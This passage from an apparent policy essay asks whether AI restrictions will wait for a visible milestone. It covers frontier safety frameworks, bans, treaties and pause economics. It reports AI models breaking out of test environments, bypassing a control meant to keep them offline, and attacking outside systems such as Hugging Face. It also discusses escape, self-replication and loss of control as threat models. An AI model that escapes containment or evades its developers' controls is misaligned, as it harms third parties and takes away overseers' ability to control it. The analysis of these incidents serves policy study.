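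If most Americans already favored a pause in 2025, a lack of public support does not explain why they didn't get one. Telling a pollster that one favors a pause is much easier than getting a legislator to put it ahead of jobs, prices or competition with China. An incident might still help by making AI safety urgent for people who already support it. This is closer to what Kingdon and Birkland describe than the idea that an event has to settle the argument about danger.

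## What would count as a first demonstration in AI?

An event can prompt a restriction only if people can tell that it has happened. A cloned child would have a date of birth, and a DNA test could confirm that the child was a clone. AI has no single equivalent, because people fear several capabilities and developers usually improve each a little at a time. Three of these capabilities recur in companies' safety rules and in the American bill to ban superintelligence: automating AI research, giving decisive help with a mass-casualty weapon, and escaping developers' control. Each could pass through the same four levels as the atomic bomb.

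| Level | Automated AI research | Help with a weapon | Escape from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor result | AI writes research code that people check | AI designs a virus that infects only bacteria | a model gets around a restriction inside a test |
| Proof of principle | AI completes a small research project alone | in a laboratory study, novices with AI do much better at relevant tasks | a model breaks out and enters outside systems, and people stop it |
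| Full demonstration | AI develops its own successor | someone makes a usable weapon that they could not have made alone | a model keeps running where nobody can shut it down |
| First use | a company relies on AI to develop its models | an attack | the same event |

### Automated research

Automated research is the least likely of the three to have a first demonstration that can be dated, because engineers hand the work over task by task. OpenAI's safety framework nevertheless gives two signs that a model has reached the highest level of self-improvement. The first, an AI that works as a superhuman research scientist, is vague. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that AI already outperforms people at some narrow tasks, and that OpenAI has not explained what more a superhuman researcher would have to do. The second sign is a model generation's worth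 of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI could measure this only in retrospect.

Outsiders would probably see little, because the work happens inside the company and faster releases could have other causes, such as more computing power. According to the same critique, outside bodies tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none assessed it for self-improvement.

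Automated research would come before the danger, since research harms nobody directly. People fear that it might produce superintelligence before anyone has prepared for it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that the rapid rise of machine intelligence, including the possibility that AI will repeatedly improve itself, calls for "extreme caution." Automated research would be a precursor result for superintelligence, as Dolly the sheep was for human cloning, but it would be harder to show to the public.

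### Help with a weapon

An attack would have an exact date, but investigators might never establish what the AI had contributed. To call its help decisive, they would have to know that the attackers would have failed without it. Scientists can measure such help more safely by giving volunteers laboratory tasks, letting only some of them use AI, and comparing the two groups' success rates. The result is a matter of degree, not a yes or no, and nobody can ethically continue the experiment until someone has a weapon. Flu researchers faced a similar limit when they tested altered viruses on ferrets.

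The first full demonstration that outsiders see may therefore be an attack. Anyone who wants to act before then has to rely on test results or precursors. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites one such precursor, the recent use of AI to create new viruses, but gives no details. In the best-known case, from 2025, scientists in California used AI to design viruses that infect only bacteria. These viruses were far from being a weapon, but they showed that AI could write a working viral genome.

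### Escape from control

An escape comes closest to having a clear date, because a model either gets out of the environment where its developers have confined it or does not. But a brief escape is not the kind people fear most, in which the model copies itself onto other computers and nobody can shut it down.

Even the developer may be slow to notice an escape. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had found a way onto the internet. Outsiders depend on the company or the victims to tell them. A clumsy escape attempt would be a warning, but if the model were skilled enough, its first escape could itself be the disaster.

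OpenAI did not set a firm threshold for this kind of escape when it revised its framework in April 2025. It put self-replication and resistance to shutdown among its new "research" categories, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The Decoder reported that these categories cover risks the company does not yet understand well or cannot yet test for adequately. European law has since pushed companies to go further. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 for models covered by the EU's AI Act, includes risk tiers for loss of control.

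### Rules that wait for a demonstration

Developers of the most capable AI models have written restrictions that take effect only when a model shows a specified capability. Anthropic published its first such policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI published a similar policy that December. The nearest parallel among the six technologies is the FAA's exception for supersonic flights without a boom, although under that rule a demonstration could lift a restriction rather than trigger one.

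OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. The company may not release a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the "Critical" level could do harm even before release, and the company must have such safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which a model can reach in either of two ways:

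- It finds unknown software flaws of every level of severity in many well-defended critical systems, and writes working attacks on them, without human help.
- It plans and carries out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, when someone has given it only a general goal.

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached this level, and it announced this the next day. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored it for risky actions during training and testing, and paused any internal work on it that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

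OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that Astra had the capability. Its rule applied once the company could no longer show that the capability was absent, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the FAA's ban did with aircraft companies. The restriction was pre-emptive if it is dated from the first version of OpenAI's framework, published about 32 months before the finding. It was a very quick reaction if it is dated from the new controls, which began only after the finding.

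The threshold only delayed Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, four weeks after the finding, according to Axios. The framework permits this because it requires sufficient safeguards but lets the company decide what is sufficient. According to the critique of the self-improvement threshold, OpenAI has never defined what protections would meet the Critical standard.

Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy in February, it separated what it would do on its own from what it recommended to the industry. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company said that its capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. This is a serious problem because a rule of this type works only if people can agree that the demonstration has happened.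 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect less than five months after the February announcement.

These policies have nevertheless influenced governments. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, describes them as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act.

### What followed ChatGPT

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI mainly by its use, such as in hiring or policing, and had no specific rules for models that can do many different things. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the act that the EU adopted in 2024 did have such rules. ChatGPT was a visible milestone that probably made the rules stronger and more urgent, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because EU governments had been drafting provisions on "general purpose AI" since late 2021.

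Under the act, developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so officials do not have to wait for it to do anything dangerous. These rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine developers who break them a year later, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

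The 2023 pause letter came about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. No major laboratory paused its training in response, and no government imposed a moratorium.

American policy changed before the incidents of summer 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before their release. PPC Land noted that 17 months earlier he had revoked President Joe Biden's order, which placed requirements on developers. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), signed by advocates, complained that the government had still not published the framework for the reviews.

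### Models in other people's systems

In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described another case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

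The OpenAI incident is better evidence about escape, because Anthropic's models did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic's cases show more about what a model does once it is outside. The company found that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. When the British institute replayed its own scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real and unrelated person. The incidents were a proof of principle for escape. They also caused the first harm, since the models entered systems whose owners had not agreed to any test.

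OpenAI is the clearest case of a developer restricting itself because of an incident. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, cites the attack and the Astra finding as reasons for further restrictions. The company paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold. It introduced new monitoring as well, which uses additional computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of that used by the activity it monitors.

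Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, an incident prompted at least some of the action that warnings from the company's own experts had not.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version planned for release in October, is less directly linked to an incident. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Although the stated reason was a test result, OpenAI had announced in August that it would demand stronger evidence of aligned behavior, citing the Hugging Face attack. The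 incident may therefore have raised the standard that the model failed. OpenAI continued the product line and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for oversight.

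Journalists connected the accord with the incidents. Basu called it Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Mascellino linked the incidents to the accord's clause that companies should ensure models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." That clause makes the connection likely, but none of the passages quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) mentions an incident. The newspaper also reported that the meeting followed suggestions from technology executives that they should slow down or risk losing control.

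The accord restricts very little. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal duty and does not ban the development of any capability. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, noted that the signatories had already adopted several of its measures. She added that such controls do not always work, since the model that attacked Hugging Face had bypassed a control meant to keep it off the internet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start."

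The signatories first set dates on December 3, when they met the administration's AI task force. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The White House said the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The task force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

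### The superintelligence bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cited the incidents when they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3. They said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their models had hacked other companies' systems, and accused the companies of taking no meaningful steps to keep their promises to stop if safety fell behind. The accusation was unfair to OpenAI, which had announced its training pause two weeks earlier, although it released Astra the same day Sanders and Casar announced the bill.

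Axios described Sanders's demand for a pause as renewed, so the incidents gave him a new argument for a policy he already favored. As Kingdon's account would predict, the proposal came from someone who had been looking for an occasion to make it.

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The accompanying pause on advanced AI development would last until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

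The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor characteristics." Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people and to modify its own functions. The restriction would begin at something like a precursor result, which is a sensible way to ban a capability before its full demonstration. But this is also why a critic could object that the bill would outlaw AI already in use.

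Cappelletti (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. That same week, Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Neither chamber had passed the bill by early December.

| Response | Date | Force | Did its makers cite an incident? |
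|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | appeal | no |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | adopted 2024, applied from August 2025 | law | no |
| US executive order | June 2026 | voluntary review | not the Hugging Face attack, which came later |
| OpenAI's controls on Astra | August 2026 | company policy | no, test results |
| OpenAI's training pause | August 2026 | company decision | yes, along with test results |
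| Superintelligence bill | September 2026 | not passed | yes |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | company decision | no, test results |
| White House accord | September 2026 | voluntary | not in the quoted passages |

The only binding law in the table came before the incidents of 2026. The two responses whose makers clearly cited those incidents were one company's temporary decision and a bill that has not passed. This is weak support for the idea that AI restrictions depend on a visible event, although five months is a short time to pass a law.

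### Have the milestones already arrived?

Some experts think the July incident was the milestone. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's model had "outsmarted its creators," exploited an unknown flaw in the company's code and attacked another company. If that was not Critical, he argued, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. Another expert thought Critical might require finding a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control over a computer's operating system. OpenAI had been treating its newest model at the time, GPT-5.6, as High.

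OpenAI has the better case on the first of the two routes to Critical, since a single incident does not show that a model can break into many well-defended critical systems. Wildeford's argument is stronger on the second route, which requires only a new kind of attack that the model plans and carries out itself. On that route, the answer depends on whether the targets were well defended and whether the method was new. Under the framework, OpenAI decides both questions.

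Nobody has reported a full demonstration, such as a model that kept running after its developers tried to shut it down, an attack that would have failed without AI, or an AI that developed its successor alone. Some people therefore argue that nothing decisive has happened. But biologists paused their research in 1974 after a proof of principle, when nobody had reported a bacterium spreading cancer. People who disagree about whether the milestone has arrived are often talking about different levels of demonstration.

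A milestone can also be politically decisive if it leads to a binding restriction, but so far none of the 2026 incidents has led to one. This delay is not yet unusual, since biologists took longer to call for a pause in recombinant DNA research. But the biologists put off the experiments that worried them until they had agreed on precautions. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and released Astra before completing the promised changes to its framework.

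## Would waiting for a milestone leave time to act on AI?

A government that waits for a full demonstration before restricting AI may not have enough time to act afterward, and may no longer be able to control the technology. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within days of the paper on Dolly the sheep, but the EU took about three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that political institutions move slowly. Four years ago, he writes, AI models struggled to produce one sensible line of code, and they now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

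Slow institutions could still restrict the technology later if it remained controllable. The greater worry is passing a point after which effective restriction is no longer feasible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by independent experts for policymakers, warned that waiting for stronger evidence could "make mitigation impossible" if AI capabilities leapt suddenly.

### How governments could lose the option

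In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where researchers have proposed an international halt. He rates five of the developments as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and governments' refusal to accept inspections. The spread of chips, cheaper training and the copying of trained models matter most here.

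Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialized chips, so a government that wants to limit training has to know where the chips are. For now this is fairly easy, because a few factories make nearly all the best chips and most of the computing power is in large data centers. But smugglers move chips without leaving records, and governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips. Even if inspectors accounted for 99 percent of the world's supply, the missing chips could be enough for a dangerous training run.

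Training a model to a given level of ability also takes less computation as researchers improve their methods. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a model takes 10,000 chips to train today. At the slow rate, about 41 chips could train it in the same time five years from now, and a single chip would be enough within nine years. At the fast rate, three chips would be enough after two years. The range is too wide to date the point of no return, but even at the slow rate, any system that relies on watching large data centers would eventually fail.

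The third danger begins once a developer has trained the model. A model consists of numbers called weights. The weights of the leading openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers routinely make many copies during training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A government can therefore restrict training by concentrating on large data centers, but to restrict use it would have to watch small clusters of chips everywhere.

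This makes a trained model harder to contain than the altered flu viruses of 2011. The ferret papers described only a method, while someone who copies a model's weights has the working product. If the model could also spread by itself, containing it might require extreme measures. Barnett mentions a RAND report that discusses shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and he doubts that even these would be certain to work.

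Barnett wants governments to stop before anyone trains a "catastrophically dangerous" model. His definition includes models that could greatly speed up the development of more dangerous ones. By that definition, the point of no return could come with automated AI research, before anyone has fully demonstrated superintelligence.

He concedes that nobody can say where any of these points lies, and concludes that governments should act early. An unknown deadline is a good reason for cheap preparation but a weaker reason for an immediate ban, because the deadline could be many years away. He mostly recommends preparation. Governments would record where chips are, require new chips to report their location, restrict exports of chipmaking equipment and make companies disclose dangerous capabilities. He also wants the United States and China to start sharing information about their largest data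 centers.

Many employees of the AI companies also want preparation. Nolan (2026) reported in July that they had asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed that they had not asked anyone to slow down yet (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Their request is close to what Carlsmith calls building the brakes.

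### A ban on large training runs

Barnett and his colleagues have also drafted the ban that such preparation would make possible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model.

| Arithmetic operations used in training | Proposed rule |
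|---|---|
| Below 10²² | no approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | prohibited |

The ban would begin at 10²⁴ operations of training computation, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks. Some models had already passed that limit by 2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train another with that much computation. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the number of operations, which anyone can count.

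Countries would have 120 days to move every large cluster of chips into facilities open to inspectors. An unmonitored cluster could have at most the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would need about two years to perform 10²⁴. Training a prohibited model in secret on a cluster small enough to be legal would therefore be slow.

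The coalition would also restrict research, because better methods would otherwise let developers train dangerous models below the threshold. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so governments could monitor them through interviews and whistleblower reports. The halt might last for decades. Countries could impose sanctions on violators and, if those failed, disrupt their projects.

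The agreement would be pre-emptive, since nobody has demonstrated superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite the 1995 blinding laser protocol as a precedent for preventing a dangerous new technology, but armies had already built working lasers by then, and the protocol still lets them build more. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, another of their examples, is a better comparison for what the agreement would require AI companies to give up. The major naval powers scrapped dozens of warships under that treaty, and AI companies would likewise be giving up something they already do.

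Scher and colleagues admit other drawbacks. The world would lose some beneficial AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. They also acknowledge that countries lack the political will for such an agreement, and suggest building up to it in stages.

Their plan assumes that people can safely keep running existing models. That assumption became harder to make in August 2026, when OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. If a released model proved catastrophically dangerous, a limit on new training would come too late to contain it.

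### What early restriction could cost

People who would rather wait fear that early rules will target the wrong thing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, governments that act too early can entrench measures that do not work. Many American bills are flawed, according to a commentary in Lawfare, because they treat AI as one unchanging technology, so their definitions may not fit future models. Britain's 1990 rule on cloning had a similar flaw, since it did not cover the method later used to create Dolly. A limit on training computation could fail in the same way if developers found a training method that needed much less of it, or made models more capable by running them for longer after training.

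Grace replies that "obstruction doesn't need discernment." Regulators who barely understand an industry slow it down all the time, usually by accident. She is probably right that a clumsy rule could slow AI as a whole. But it might slow medical software more than it slows the most dangerous research, in which case it would delay useful products without giving society much protection.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that early policy can help produce the missing evidence. It quotes an account of ozone research: "it was the prediction that motivated people to check for damage." A rule that makes companies test their models and report the results can be useful even if officials have not yet identified the right danger. It is also less restrictive than a ban, so a mistake would do less harm.

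Delay could also deprive people of large benefits. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that superintelligence might cure the diseases and aging that kill most of them. He compares building it to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97 percent:

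(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

The result depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33 percent. Where delay makes the launch safer, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He notes that he reached a different result in 2003 when he included future generations, since even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. Someone who cares about future generations can therefore accept his calculations and still reject early development. Grace adds that narrower AI might bring some of the medical benefits without superintelligence, though nobody knows how many.

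Bostrom's advice on timing also conflicts with Barnett's. For many of the cases he models, Bostrom recommends that developers reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." By then the weights would exist, and Barnett thinks control becomes hardest once they do. Bostrom's plan could work if one careful developer kept the weights secure. It would be much riskier if someone could steal them, or if several companies reached the capability at about the same time.

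Competition is the objection companies feel most directly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that employees who signed the July statement acknowledged that no company could risk slowing down alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the forecasting group AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year.

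Grace answers with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build AI, which costs 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other, but if either builds, the AI may destroy everything, and then both lose 10. With these payoffs, if the risk of destruction is below 45 percent, each player does best to build, whatever the other does. Between 45 and 90 percent, each does best to copy the other, so both will hold back if each trusts the other to do so. Above 90 percent, neither should build.

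With the payoffs Grace made up, her game predicts a race, because most estimates of the danger are well below 45 percent. But her payoffs make extinction no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction counted as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, two players who trusted each other would hold back at any risk above about 8 percent. The argument about rivals therefore depends on how bad each government thinks the worst outcome would be and whether it can verify what the other is doing.

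A government that waits for the milestone would still have to restrain its rivals afterward. Waiting helps only if the milestone frightens both sides into an agreement, but it could speed up the race instead, as the American response to the first satellite shows.

The last objection is that some dangers become clear only when people build the technology. Google DeepMind acts partly on this view in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). It works on some risks now and defers others until it knows more about the relevant capabilities, since new evidence may show that a worry was unfounded or suggest a better solution. But for severe harms, it says waiting for conclusive evidence is "not a viable option." It expects to foresee the deferred risks in time as long as safety research speeds up too. Carlsmith points out that safety work takes time even if AI does most of it, so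 a fast developer may not be able to use what it learns before building the next model.

### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

Two economists at MIT have modeled this trade-off. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, which happens as a company scales a technology up, from learning by waiting, which happens as time passes. Doing may expose society to a harm that nobody can undo, while waiting postpones any benefits. The model makes several assumptions:

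- The technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. A larger scale brings society more benefit if it is good and more harm if it is bad.
- Nobody can reverse an increase in scale.
- The company is more willing to gamble than society, because it captures more of the gains or ignores some of the harm.
- The company knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does.
- The regulator can observe the scale and enforce a limit on it.

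The best policy under these assumptions is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, and forbids the company to go further. The regulator can raise the limit after good news and hold it after bad news, but it cannot undo the scale already reached. Below the limit, the company chooses its own pace and pays no tax.

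Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives society the best result that can be guaranteed whatever the company knows and however much it likes to gamble. If the company knows nothing extra, the regulator can do no better than steer the technology itself, and the limit achieves the same result. If the company knows more, it may choose to go slower than the limit. Society would want to slow down then too, because it is less willing to gamble than the company. Among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through, provided the number of possible scales is finite.

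The model has a single company and no foreign rival, and it does not determine where the limit should be. A regulator would also need a measure of scale that tracked the danger, which nobody has for AI. Still, the result suggests that a regulator could set a limit now and adjust it after each milestone, instead of imposing a permanent ban or waiting for a disaster before restricting anything. The regulator could do this only if it already had the power to enforce a limit.

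A two-period example, invented by the author and not taken from Koh and Sanguanmoo, shows why the value of waiting depends on what people learn. A technology has a 90 percent chance of being good, in which case it brings a gain of 10 in each period that people use it. Otherwise it causes a single irreversible loss of 200. If waiting one period reveals anything, it reveals that a bad technology is bad, and people then do not build it. Waiting never makes a good technology look bad. The expected values are:

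- **Build now:** 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −2
- **Wait, with an 80 percent chance of exposing a bad technology:** 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 200 = 5
- **Wait, learn nothing and build anyway:** 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11
- **Never build:** 0

Waiting is the best choice if it is informative and the worst if people learn nothing and build anyway. It is better than never building only if it has more than a 55 percent chance of exposing a bad technology. A pause without safety research or testing could easily have a lower chance.

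To add learning by doing to the example, suppose developers first build a small version with a tenth of the gains and losses, and it always reveals whether the technology is bad. Building the small version first is worth 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.9, more than waiting. But if the small version could cause the full loss, the value falls to −10.1. People who want to learn by building and people who want an early ban may therefore disagree mainly about whether a dangerous AI would first fail on a small scale.

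Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face. The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence about whether the signatories were right, since building now is a bad bet in the invented example even though it turns out well nine times in ten.

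Gan examines the narrower question of when to use a pause of fixed length. In his scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at almost everything. If development continues at full speed, there is a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control. If a developer pauses for 12 months at the start and puts the freed computing power into safety research, the chance falls to 15 percent. Pausing early helps more because safety research protects every model built after it but cannot undo risks already taken.

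In Gan's model, waiting to pause helps when stronger AI makes safety research more productive and early findings lose their value. If productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to pause is after about nine months. Even then, waiting only lowers the final risk from 30 percent to 27. A pause in the last month would increase the danger, because a dangerous model would already be running and little future risk would be left to reduce. Gan took the scenario's numbers from forecasters' judgments, so the percentages mean little by themselves. The pattern is more informative, and it gives little support to delaying a pause until the end.

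### How AI compares with the six technologies

Whether governments will restrict AI early also depends on the conditions that seemed to matter in the six earlier cases. AI meets some of the conditions that would make a restriction enforceable. But the earliest bans were easy to accept because the technologies they covered had little value, and AI is valuable.

| Condition | AI in late 2026 | Closest of the six cases | Effect on early restriction |
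|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial and military value | high | recombinant DNA, for commercial value | makes it harder |
| Profitable products along the way | many | none | makes it harder |
| Frontier developers | few, mostly in the United States and China | blinding lasers | makes agreement easier |
| Supply of essential equipment | a few chip factories | none | makes enforcement easier |
| Line to prohibit | not agreed | gain-of-function research | makes it harder |

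The most serious obstacle is AI's high value. Low demand was the only condition that seemed to help societies both adopt bans early and keep them, and demand for AI is strong. Barnett notes that investors are paying for data centers on the assumption that AI will keep improving. He also expects a war between the United States and China to increase the pressure for more advanced AI, since either side might hope for a decisive advantage. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the military need for blinding lasers, but it seems unlikely that one would do the same for AI.

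Acting in time is harder when the steps toward a dangerous technology are profitable. Germany's ban on human cloning did not take away any product that fertility clinics were selling. A limit on AI training meant to prevent a distant danger would also block the products companies plan to sell next year, because the models they sell are steps toward the ones people fear.

The small number of developers is more encouraging. Two governments have authority over most of them, so an agreement could begin with two parties. In 1995 a change of position by the United States alone was enough to make the laser ban possible. But the United States gave up little by accepting that ban, whereas today either government might fear that holding back on AI would give the other a decisive lead.

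Governments' greatest advantage in restricting AI, compared with the technologies they banned earliest, may be the limited supply of chips. A frontier developer needs thousands of chips that only a few factories can make, so AI, unlike embryo editing, meets Sandberg's condition of large and visible facilities. But ease of detection did not explain the timing of the six restrictions, and this advantage will gradually weaken as training gets cheaper.

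Finally, there is no agreed threshold for a ban. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) describes the October 2025 call for a ban as concerning AI that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Sanders and Casar's bill would also cover AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. An inspector could not safely test whether a model meets either of the first two definitions, and some people already dispute whether current models meet the third. A limit of 10²⁴ operations is much clearer, but developers have already crossed it, and each improvement in training methods makes it a poorer measure of danger.
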